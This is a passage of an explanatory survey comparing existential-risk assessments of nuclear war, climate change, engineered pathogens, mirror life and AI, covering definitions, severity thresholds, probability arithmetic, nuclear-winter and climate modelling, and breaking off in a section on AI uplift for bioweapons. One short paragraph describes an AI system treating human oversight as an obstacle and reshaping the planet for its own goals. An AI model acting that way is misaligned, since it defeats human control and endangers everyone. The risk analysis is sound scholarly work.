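# Combined assessments of existential risk: nuclear war, climate change, biological threats, mirror life and AI

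## What counts as an existential risk, and which threats are compared

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or will permanently lose its long-term potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm severe enough to set back civilisation, whether or not humanity could recover. Nuclear war, climate change, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI) are regularly classed as one or both. Since 2024, mirror life has regularly been included too. The term refers to hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that known life uses.

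Most specialists work on one of these threats, but a combined assessment compares several. A panel may agree on a verdict, forecasters may give each threat a probability, modellers may estimate how many years of healthy life could be lost, or a government may list the threats in a national risk register. Some assessments then put all the threats on one scale or in one ranking. Definitions of catastrophe differ greatly between assessments, so readers need to know which one was used to understand the results.

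### Bostrom, Ord and the US Congress

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect (scope) and how badly (intensity). Scope is personal, local or global. Intensity is "endurable" if the victims can recover or cope, and "terminal" if they die or suffer harm that permanently ruins their prospects. For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. They threaten to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

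That definition excludes many catastrophes. Bostrom classed moderate global warming and a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable. He also excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, since humanity's potential would survive it. But he counted a danger as an existential risk whenever the people facing it could not rule it out. The first atomic test met that standard because there was some concern at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have.

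The philosopher Toby Ord gave a shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020): an existential risk "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen adopted this definition in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) and specified that it covers permanent stagnation, collapse without recovery, and dystopia as well as extinction. They also adopted Ord's notion of a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe from another cause more likely or harder to survive. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation by itself but could push the combatants towards weapons that would.

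The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom and Ord do, as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Anything else that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide is a global catastrophic risk. A permanent world dictatorship that kept everybody alive would therefore be an existential catastrophe for Bostrom and Ord but would fall into a lesser category under the Act. The Act also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats", which has a lower threshold than the other two terms because the failure of critical infrastructure is enough to meet it. An earlier text of the bill mentioned human extinction in that definition, but the enacted text does not.

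The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) identified two problems with the extinction-only definition in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so at most *premature* extinction can be the catastrophe. And if our descendants evolved into another species, the end of ours need not be a catastrophe. Even with those problems fixed, the definition leaves out cases that worry people in the field just as much. The survivors of a nuclear war or a pandemic might live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer.

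Greaves's remedy is to define an existential catastrophe as any event that is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This works only if premature extinction is enormously bad, and Greaves concedes that some views in population ethics do not clearly imply that it is.

The wider definition is also harder to apply in practice, because deaths are much easier to count than the other outcomes it includes. In *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, the forecasting researcher who writes as Jhrosenberg recalled trying to stay close to Ord's wording when drafting questions for forecasters. After several interviews with experts, the team still had no satisfactory test for whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had occurred, let alone the destruction of humanity's potential.

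Climate change shows how much the choice of definition can matter. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, stressed that the first assessment under the Act did not identify climate change as an existential risk. There were substantive reasons for this, but the statute also set extinction as the test. Under that test, a climate that permanently left the Earth able to feed only a fraction of its present population would not count as existential. The dispute over whether climate change is "existential" is therefore partly about its effects on harvests and temperatures and partly about what the word means.

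### How the list grew

Concern about existential risk began with nuclear weapons. In the 1950s, Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell were already warning that these weapons could cause human extinction. In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues trace the idea through the anti-nuclear movement and Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1981), and write that climate change made many more people think about global threats.

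Bostrom's 2002 paper then listed eleven risks of sudden extinction alone, in rough order of how probable he thought them. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (self-replicating machines the size of bacteria) came first and nuclear war second. Third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down, followed by badly programmed superintelligence and a genetically engineered pathogen. Runaway global warming came last. Bostrom said he meant the order as a starting point for discussion.

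Two books soon followed, *Our Final Century?* (2003) by the astronomer Martin Rees and *Catastrophe* (2004) by the American judge Richard Posner. Rees pointed out that supply chains are fragile, so any disaster that interrupted food and power would soon make cities uninhabitable. By 2020 Ord was using six classes of risk: natural events, nuclear weapons, biological threats, environmental damage, unaligned AI (systems whose goals conflict with human ones), and unknown future dangers. Nanotechnology, Bostrom's first choice, no longer had its own class. In 2022 Congress wrote into law a list of examples that included pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and "emerging technologies".

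The literature on existential risk grew along with the lists of threats. Jehn and colleagues counted about ten documents from 2010 and more than 150 from 2023, though some mention these risks only in passing. AI is the subject of the most papers, followed closely by climate change. The number of papers reflects how much attention a risk gets, and the fate of nanotechnology is a reason not to treat it as a measure of danger.

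### How each threat could kill on a global scale

The five threats reach large numbers of people by quite different routes. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the research on these routes.

Most deaths from a nuclear war could come from famine. Smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields would rise into the upper atmosphere and dim the sun for years, so crops would fail far from the fighting. Climate modellers disagree about how much smoke there would be.

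Climate change causes harm through drought, flood, heat, famine and the spread of disease. It may also aggravate other threats. There is still dispute over whether these effects together could cause the collapse of civilisation or extinction.

An engineered pathogen is a virus or other agent that someone has altered to be more dangerous than anything in nature. It could escape or be released deliberately. In a "wildfire" scenario, the outbreak disrupts food, water, power and policing, and society collapses. In a "stealth" scenario, an agent with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before anyone falls ill.

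Mirror life would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness to those in all known organisms. Predators would probably be unable to consume mirror bacteria, and immune systems might fail to stop them, so they could spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in humans, animals and plants. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work aimed at making them.

AI could contribute to catastrophe if people use it to make war more destructive or to advance dangerous research faster than governments can respond. The most direct route to extinction is loss of control. A system more capable than people, with different goals, might treat human oversight as an obstacle and alter the planet to suit those goals, whether or not anyone survived.

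### Severity thresholds

Except for loss of control over AI, these routes start with mass death, and how far beyond that they would go is uncertain. An assessor therefore has to pick a severity threshold, the amount of harm an event must do to count. Common choices include extinction, the death of 10% of humanity (about 800 million people today) and one million deaths. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, suggested that 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage would count as a global catastrophe.

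The exact definitions also matter. In the forecasting tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the contest, raises the question of whether anything in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe under this definition. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity by ÓhÉigeartaigh's figures, which is many times the million-death threshold but less than 10%.

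Moving the threshold can turn a ranking upside down. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at a conference in Oxford for the chance of various disasters before 2100, each at three levels of harm. A billion deaths, their middle level, was then about 15% of humanity. These are the median answers for four of the threats:

| Threat | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
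|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

A natural pandemic that kills a million people is six times as likely as an AI disaster that does so. The two are equally likely to occur at the scale of a billion deaths, but human extinction from AI is a hundred times as likely as extinction from a natural pandemic. AI therefore ranks last among the threats at a million deaths and first at extinction.

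The figures themselves are unreliable because this was an informal poll of people who had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, Sandberg and Bostrom left out non-responses, and the questionnaire did not ask about climate change. The reversal is more robust. If every AI estimate were divided by ten, AI would still be far below natural pandemics in the first column and well above them in the last.

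Changing the unit can have the same effect as changing the threshold. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports on a Lancet Commission that counted years of healthy life lost by 2100. Its list of 17 threats included both obesity and nuclear war, but the commission gave only two of the 17 a "non-zero" risk of causing extinction this century.

### Probability over a period, conditional probability and expected loss

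A probability means little without the period it covers. If a threat has a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of striking each year, the probability that it strikes at least once is about 3% over thirty years (1 − 0.999³⁰) and about 9.5% over a century. Published estimates use different periods. The US Act requires estimates for the next thirty years, Ord wrote about the coming century, and many surveys cover the time from the year they were conducted to 2100.

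Now suppose that if A strikes, it has a 2% chance of killing all 8 billion people and otherwise kills 800 million. The 2% is a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another has happened. The risk of extinction from A over the century is 9.5% × 2%, or 0.19%.

Expected loss is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. For A that comes to 0.095 × (0.98 × 800 million + 0.02 × 8 billion), or about 90 million deaths. Threat B has a 90% chance of striking during the century and would kill 100 million people if it did, so its expected loss is also 90 million deaths. B is far more likely than A to kill at least a million people, but only A could cause extinction. Expected deaths also exclude the people who would never be born if humanity died out. Bostrom has argued that on many theories of value even a small cut in existential risk is worth an enormous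 amount, and a reader who accepts that will consider A worse than B.

The same arithmetic explains the flip in the 2008 survey. Dividing the last column by the first gives a rough estimate of how likely respondents thought extinction was once a disaster had killed a million people. It is rough because the ratio of two medians is not generally the median of the individual ratios. The result is about 1 in 1,200 for a natural pandemic, 1 in 30 for nuclear war and 1 in 2 for AI. Respondents thought AI was less likely than a natural pandemic to kill a million people, but much more likely to cause extinction if it did. A single combined figure for each threat would hide this difference, which is a good reason for the U.S. Code's requirement to estimate likelihood and consequences separately.

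### Breadth against precision

Unlike threats are worth assessing together partly because they can have similar physical effects. As the Future of Humanity Institute observed, an asteroid impact, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and aerosols into the atmosphere and disturb the climate, so someone who studied only one of them might miss a remedy that works for all three. Another reason is that money and attention are scarce, and anyone who divides them among the threats is already comparing those threats, whether explicitly or not.

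Assessing many threats together can also expose gaps. Several respondents to the 2008 survey wrote in climate disasters that the questionnaire had left out. Other dangers span more than one field. A pathogen designed with the help of AI belongs to both biosecurity and AI safety, and researchers in either field could leave it to those in the other.

The drawback is that very different kinds of evidence have to take the same form. Astronomers have found about 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, so Ord could estimate the chance of an impact by one of that size in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. No such catalogue exists for engineered pathogens or AI. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, probabilities of extinction are hard to determine because some of the events are extremely rare, some have no precedent, and some would result from several causes acting together. Estimates also differ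 in what they measure. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) note in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that some studies estimate the chance of extinction, others estimate the chance of a lesser catastrophe or a collapse of civilisation, and others don't specify a severity.

Overlapping causes are hard to classify, even in a careful list. Jehn and colleagues describe growing criticism that assessing hazards one by one neglects how exposed and vulnerable people are and how well they respond, which also affect the harm. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen similarly argue that AI can already raise the risk from other sources, for instance by contributing to an arms race between states. If such an arms race ended in nuclear war, an assessor who listed AI and nuclear weapons separately would have to assign the deaths to one of them or count them twice.

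## Nuclear war and climate change: evidence from records and physical models

Researchers have more data on nuclear war and climate change than on the other threats, but the data cover different parts of the problem. There has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so the evidence consists of many years without one, a number of close calls, and computer models of the fires such a war would start and their effects. Climate change is already happening, so scientists can measure much more of the path from cause to harm before they have to rely on models, and then on judgement.

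### The chance of nuclear war

The risk from nuclear war depends on how likely a war is and how much harm it would do. These need separate treatment because evidence about one is almost no help in estimating the other. Even a perfect model of smoke, for example, would not help predict whether two governments will fight.

The simplest evidence on the chance of nuclear war is the base rate. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, which gives a record of about 80 years without a nuclear exchange. If the chance of an exchange is the same every year, p, then the probability of getting through 80 years without one is (1 − p)⁸⁰. Readers can use this formula to check how well different values of p fit the record.

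| Yearly chance (p) | Probability of 80 years without an exchange | Chance of an exchange in the next 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 14% |
| 1% | 45% | 26% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 68% |

By the usual statistical convention, the record counts against any value of p that would make it less than 5% likely, which here means yearly chances above about 3.7%. The record sets no lower limit, and a yearly chance of one in a million would also be consistent with it.

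A single estimate of p requires an assumption, made before looking at the record, about how likely each value of p is. Laplace's rule of succession treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely and gives (0 + 1)/(80 + 2), or 1.2% a year. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values near 0 and near 1 and gives 0.5/81, or about 0.6%. The same record implies a 27% chance of an exchange over the next thirty years under Laplace's assumption and about 15% under the Jeffreys prior, allowing for the remaining uncertainty in p.

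There are also good reasons to doubt that p is constant. The number of nuclear states has grown from one to nine, arsenals have shrunk since the 1980s, and relations between the powers have repeatedly improved and worsened. The record also has a survivorship bias, because hardly anyone would be left to record a war that killed nearly everybody. A history with no nuclear exchange is therefore weaker evidence against the very worst wars than against limited ones.

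Near misses provide some evidence about the risk of nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers on a Soviet submarine argued over whether to fire a nuclear torpedo while American ships dropped practice depth charges around them. In 1979, a training exercise that simulated a Soviet attack appeared on live American warning screens. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm.

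An analyst can turn such events into a probability by multiplying how often they occur by the chance that one of them ends in war. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, did this in 2008 for one route to war, a repeat of the Cuban crisis. He counted about three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis (6% a year), and guessed that one in three would do so. He put the chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and used the same range for the chance that this would escalate to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.02% to 0.5% chance per year of full-scale war by this route.

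The top of that range is 25 times the bottom, and the whole spread comes from two numbers that nobody can measure. It is also unclear whether a near miss is evidence of higher or lower risk. Petrov's false alarm may mean that avoiding war depended on one man's nerve, or that the system had enough human checks to catch a fault. Experts who forecast nuclear war have to settle such questions by judgement, and would still have to if incidents were counted better.

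### From fires to famine

The consequences of nuclear war are easier to study, because most of the steps are physics or agronomy. Nuclear explosions ignite cities, and the fires produce soot (black carbon), which absorbs sunlight. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. Sunlight heats the soot and the air around it, which tends to lift the smoke further. With less sunlight reaching the ground, the land cools, rainfall drops and crops fail.

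In 2022, a team led by researchers at Rutgers University published the most detailed attempt to follow this chain as far as the food supply in *Nature Food*. They ran six amounts of stratospheric soot through a climate model, fed the results to crop and fishery models, and calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war. The five smaller amounts represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest represents a war in which the United States and its allies fight Russia.

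| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons and explosive yield | Killed directly | Without food at the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
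| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest case, crop calories fall by an average of 7% over the first five years, which would exceed any shortfall since global records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes of soot, cropland cools by almost 15°C at its coldest and crop calories fall by about 90%.

Famine accounts for most of the deaths in every row. The Rutgers team used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, so the 360 million direct deaths in the largest war are about 5% of humanity, below the 10% threshold that combined assessments commonly use for a global catastrophe. Even a war between the United States and Russia would therefore meet that definition only if its smoke reduced food supplies enough to cause a large famine.

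The famine figures rest on strong assumptions about how people would behave. International trade in food stops, people eat all stored food in the first year, and half of the grain that would have gone to livestock feeds people instead. Each country then gives as many of its people as possible just enough to live on, and the rest get nothing. With 47 million tonnes of soot, the team found that there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared the food equally across the world. The same amount of soot could therefore starve 2.5 billion people or, in principle, nobody, depending largely on politics. Equal sharing is unlikely, since hundreds of millions of people are undernourished today even though the world has enough food.

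The models also leave out hardier crop varieties, greenhouses and foods that need little light, all of which could reduce the death toll. They omit shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and damage from ultraviolet light, which would increase the death toll. The team ran five of their six war scenarios only once each, on one climate model.

None of these cases ends in extinction. Even in the largest, over a billion people are still alive after two years, and Australia and New Zealand keep much of their food supply, though the team expected refugees to arrive there. To rate nuclear war as an extinction risk, one has to assume something outside the food models, such as that the survivors fail to recover.

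### The dispute over soot

Everything else in the table depends on the amounts in its first column, which the Rutgers team took from earlier studies of fires and targets. Scientists still argue over these amounts, and *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a split that goes back to the 1980s. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found that nuclear war would probably cool the climate severely, while those at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, have mostly doubted it. Both sides largely accept that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there.

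In 2018, a Los Alamos team simulated the fire from a single weapon and concluded that most of the soot from a war between India and Pakistan would stay too low in the atmosphere to affect the climate for long. Critics replied that the team had modelled an American suburb, which has much less to burn than a dense South Asian city, and had stopped the simulation after 40 minutes, when the fire could still have grown.

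Ross sides with the civilian scientists and stresses that the weapons laboratories have an interest in keeping nuclear strikes thinkable, because even a successful first strike makes little sense if its smoke would starve the attacker's own population. That interest is a fair reason to read the laboratories' work with care, but it isn't evidence of how high smoke rises. Ross acknowledges that opponents of nuclear weapons have a stake in the answer too.

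Congress requested the independent review that the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee assessed how well scientists understand each step in the causal chain from nuclear war to its consequences. It found that the least understood steps were the fires and their emissions, near the beginning, and human behaviour, at the end. The committee did no modelling of its own, did not link particular wars to particular outcomes, and excluded radioactive fallout.

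It lists many unknowns about the fires. Modern cities contain different materials from the cities that burned in 1945. Researchers poorly understand how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, how much of the soot would be washed out by rain as it rises, and whether firefighters could do anything. These uncertainties compound because the amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is roughly the product of five factors: the area burned, the fuel per square metre, the share of that fuel that burns, the soot produced per kilogram burned, and the share of soot that rises high enough. If each factor could be half or double its best estimate, the result could be up to 32 times too high or too low, although some of the errors would usually cancel.

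Smoke from large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 reached the stratosphere, where it rose and spread as the models predicted. This supports the claim that smoke rises by itself once it is that high, but it does not show how much smoke a burning city would send up. The fires also delivered at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, while the smallest nuclear scenario assumes 250 times as much.

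The committee also questioned modellers' choice of war scenarios. Some earlier studies assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, but the committee thought it more likely that a country would fire about half. The largest of the committee's four suggested scenarios involves 2,000 warheads, less than half as many as the largest Rutgers case, though the committee warned that the real number could be considerably higher or lower. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the academies urged researchers at the launch to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

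The 5 billion figure describes what could follow if a very large war put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, a condition newspaper accounts often omit. It is not an estimate of what a nuclear war would probably do. Doubts about the soot don't make the low estimates reliable. A United Nations panel plans to publish its own study in 2027, the UN's first since 1988.

### From emissions to warming

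The causal chain for climate change starts with stronger evidence. People emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as the year before, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the latest Emissions Gap Report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reports that humans have warmed the planet by close to 1.4°C since pre-industrial times, and that this warming is growing by about a quarter of a degree per decade.

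Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, so warming follows total emissions to date more closely than emissions in any one year. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C. In a summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the UN Environment Programme estimates that five more years at the current rate would emit about 200 billion tonnes and add about 0.1°C to peak warming, which agrees with the IPCC's ratio.

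The main physical uncertainty is climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Each doubling adds about the same amount, so long-run warming from carbon dioxide is roughly

ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀)

where S is the sensitivity, C the concentration and C₀ the pre-industrial concentration of about 280 parts per million. At 560 parts per million, the formula gives 3°C if S is 3 and 5°C if S is 5. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, with a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. It drew on satellite and thermometer records, the study of cloud and other feedbacks, and evidence from past climates such as the last ice age. Because these lines of evidence are partly independent, the range deserves more trust than the output of any single model.

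Projections combine this physics with a guess about what governments will do. Four recent estimates of warming by 2100 under current policies are close together:

- UNEP gave 2.8°C in October 2026, and 2.6°C if countries deliver their latest pledges in full, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).
- Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by a group that analyses national policies, gave 2.7°C in November 2026, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C.
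- A separate UN report gave 2.6°C in September, as described by Borenstein (2026), in *World to surpass 1.5-degree climate goal ‘in the next few years’*.
- UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also gave 2.8°C, down from 3.1°C a year earlier.

The differences between these estimates mean little, because UNEP's figure is by convention a level that warming has about a 66% chance of staying below, while Climate Action Tracker's is a middle estimate, with even odds on either side. This is why Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the UNEP report, wrote that current policies keep warming "below 2.8°C". Year-to-year changes need the same caution, since a third of the fall in UNEP's projection in 2025 came from a change in method, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

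### How likely is extreme warming?

Warming could be much higher than the middle estimate of 2.7°C, and the chance of this can be roughly calculated by making assumptions about the uncertainty. If Climate Action Tracker's range of 2.2 to 3.4°C covers about the middle two-thirds of possible outcomes, and the distribution is log-normal, with a longer tail on the hot side, the chance of more than 4°C by 2100 is 4 or 5%, and the chance of more than 5°C is below 0.5%. If the same range covers the middle 90% instead, the chance of more than 4°C drops to about 0.25%.

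Extending the first curve to 7°C would give a probability of a few in 100,000. That number is unreliable because it depends entirely on the far end of a curve chosen for convenience, and the calculation leaves out most of what could cause such warming. Governments could abandon their current policies, a feedback that models represent badly could turn out to be strong, or emissions could continue far into the next century. Climate Action Tracker expects temperatures to keep rising after 2100 under current policies.

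One reason for concern about unlikely but severe climate outcomes is tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing even if warming stops. A 2022 review led by David Armstrong McKay estimated the threshold at about 1.5°C of warming for the Greenland ice sheet (range 0.8 to 3°C) and about 4°C for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation that carries heat north (range 1.4 to 8°C). Because these ranges are wide, the danger starts well below the best estimates, and the world may already have passed some thresholds without anyone knowing.

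Climate tipping points could make a given amount of warming far more harmful, but the evidence suggests that most would not set off runaway heating that turned, for example, 3°C of warming into 7°C. Thawing permafrost and a dying Amazon would each add perhaps a few tenths of a degree to global temperature. The Greenland ice sheet would take centuries to millennia to melt and would raise the sea by about seven metres. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation would cool northern Europe and shift tropical rains on which hundreds of millions of farmers depend.

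### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

In 2022 Luke Kemp, an existential risk researcher at Cambridge, and ten colleagues published *Climate Endgame*. They asked whether climate change could, in the worst cases, cause societies to collapse worldwide or even lead to human extinction, and they called the subject dangerously underexplored.

Their case rests partly on ordinary risk management, in which sensible planners look hardest at outcomes that are unlikely but ruinous. Climate research had instead concentrated on warming of 1.5 and 2°C, largely because the Paris Agreement made those the official goals. Counts of the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports supported their case, showing that warming of 3°C or more came up less often than its probability would justify.

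Kemp and colleagues thought that a collapse was more likely to come through famine, extreme weather, war and disease acting together than through heat alone. They estimated that about 30 million people live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, and that the number could reach 2 billion by 2070 with high emissions and fast population growth. Some of those places would be in nuclear-armed states. Studying crops, migration and conflict separately would miss how each could worsen the others, so they proposed an "integrated catastrophe assessment" that would consider them together.

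Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie replied that researchers had, if anything, overemphasized extreme scenarios. Thousands of studies of climate impacts use RCP8.5, a scenario in which the world burns far more coal and warms by more than 4°C by 2100. Energy trends have moved well away from this scenario, yet many papers treated it as the expected future. The critics also worried about the effects of apocalyptic messages, including on young people's mental health. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic climate risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study.

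Burgess and colleagues and Kemp and colleagues disagree partly because they are counting different things. Many studies examine extreme temperatures, for example by running RCP8.5 through a crop model, but they usually don't examine extreme outcomes, such as several major harvests failing while exporters close their borders. Burgess and colleagues are right that scenarios with very high emissions received more attention than their likelihood deserved, and the fall in projected warming has strengthened their point. Kemp and colleagues have the stronger case on social breakdown, which has been studied little. High warming also doesn't require RCP8.5. Moderate emissions would produce it if climate sensitivity were near 5°C, though with a lower probability.

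The National Academies gave nuclear researchers nearly the opposite advice because the two fields have different histories. Nuclear winter research began with the largest imaginable wars and has been moving towards smaller ones, while climate research developed around policy targets. Both fields lack a set of studies that covers the whole range of scenarios and gives each part of that range a weight.

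### Extinction and near-certain harm

Critics and supporters of *Climate Endgame* can agree that it is very hard to see how climate change could kill everyone directly. Heat is the most obvious way. When air is hot and humid enough, sweat no longer cools the body, and even a healthy person resting in the shade dies within hours. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that such conditions would begin to appear in some regions at about 7°C of global warming, and that at 11 or 12°C they would cover most of the places where people now live. Later experiments suggest that people can't survive temperatures as high as Sherwood and Huber assumed, so deadly conditions would appear with less warming. But high latitudes would stay habitable even at 11 or 12°C of warming, and 11°C is about four times the warming now expected by 2100.

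The remaining routes to extinction are indirect, in which climate change raises the risk of war or some other catastrophe. These are much harder to quantify, and the physical models provide almost no evidence about them.

Climate change is close to certain to cause large harm short of extinction, because it has already begun to do so. Climate Action Tracker puts the death toll from the European summer of 2026 at more than 50,000, at about half the warming that current policies imply for 2100. There is good support both for the claim that climate change is very unlikely to cause extinction and for the claim that it will very probably kill millions of people, and neither claim rebuts the other. By contrast, the most likely number of deaths from nuclear war in any given year is zero, and the expected harm comes from an event that may never occur.

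### What is measured, modelled and judged

| | Measured | Modelled | Judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Years without nuclear use; known false alarms; smoke from large forest fires | Soot from burning cities; cooling; crop losses | Chance of war; number of weapons and targets; trade, rationing and recovery |
| Climate change | Emissions; carbon dioxide in the air; warming so far | Climate sensitivity; future warming for given emissions; tipping thresholds; crop yields | Future policy; conflict and migration; whether societies would collapse or recover |

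The links in the middle column vary widely in quality. Dozens of research groups have compared their models of warming with one another and with more than a century of temperature records. Models of city fires have had far less scrutiny, so the National Academies recommended a similar programme of comparisons for nuclear war. Until that programme exists, estimates of the amount of soot will rest partly on judgement, because they depend heavily on which city and fuel the modeller assumes.

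The two chains also differ in where judgement enters. For climate change, the largest judgements come late, in estimating the political effects of warming, so a reader who distrusts them can still rely on the temperature projections. Assessing the risk of nuclear war requires judgement at the first step, which is estimating the chance that a war starts. Better models of smoke and crops could greatly narrow the range of estimated deaths from a given war, but the overall risk would still be uncertain by a factor of ten or more because nobody knows that chance.

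## Engineered pathogens, mirror life and AI: laboratory findings, tests and hazard analysis

Assessors have no long record to draw on for engineered pathogens, mirror life or AI, as they do for nuclear war (eighty years without one) and climate change (more than a century of temperature readings). Nobody has made a mirror cell, no AI system has permanently escaped human control, and there is no confirmed case of a pandemic from a deliberately engineered pathogen. Assessors therefore use evidence about parts of each danger, drawn from related past events and from tests of what people and machines can do today. For mirror life, nearly all the evidence comes from reasoning about a hypothetical organism.

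### Pandemics, accidents and weapons programmes

The World Health Organization estimated that Covid-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, equal to 0.2% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed a far larger share, but no pandemic on record has come close to causing human extinction. People live in scattered places, some usually resist any given infection, and a disease that kills its hosts quickly tends to run out of people to infect.

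These facts are less reassuring about pathogens that people have altered. Natural selection favours viruses that spread, whether or not they kill, but someone designing a weapon could try to make a virus that does both. Disease has also helped to wipe out other species. Trade in animals spread a fungal disease of amphibians around the world, and by a 2019 estimate the disease contributed to the decline of about 500 species, 90 of which are probably extinct.

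Accidents and weapons programmes resemble the feared event more closely. In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared twenty years earlier came back almost unchanged and killed roughly 700,000 people. Many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme to tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from one of its military plants and killed at least 66 people.

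Terrorists have had much less success. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried repeatedly to spread biological agents in the early 1990s and is not known to have killed anyone that way. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people, used nerve gas. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory.

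So far, the people with the skill to start a pandemic have mostly had good reasons not to, since a contagious weapon would probably infect their own side too. Groups that wanted mass death have lacked that skill, and the main worry about AI in biology is that it could give it to them.

The risk therefore depends heavily on how much AI would help. Suppose that 100 groups try to make a pandemic weapon over some period, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance rises to about 13%; if ten times, it rises to 63%. Nobody knows how many groups would try or how often they would succeed, but experiments can give some idea of how much AI would multiply each attempt's chance of success.

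### A trial with 153 novices

By 2025 AI models were scoring very well on written biology tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts worked on or advised, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. Several developers released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. But a high score on a written test doesn't show that a beginner could use the model's advice in a laboratory.

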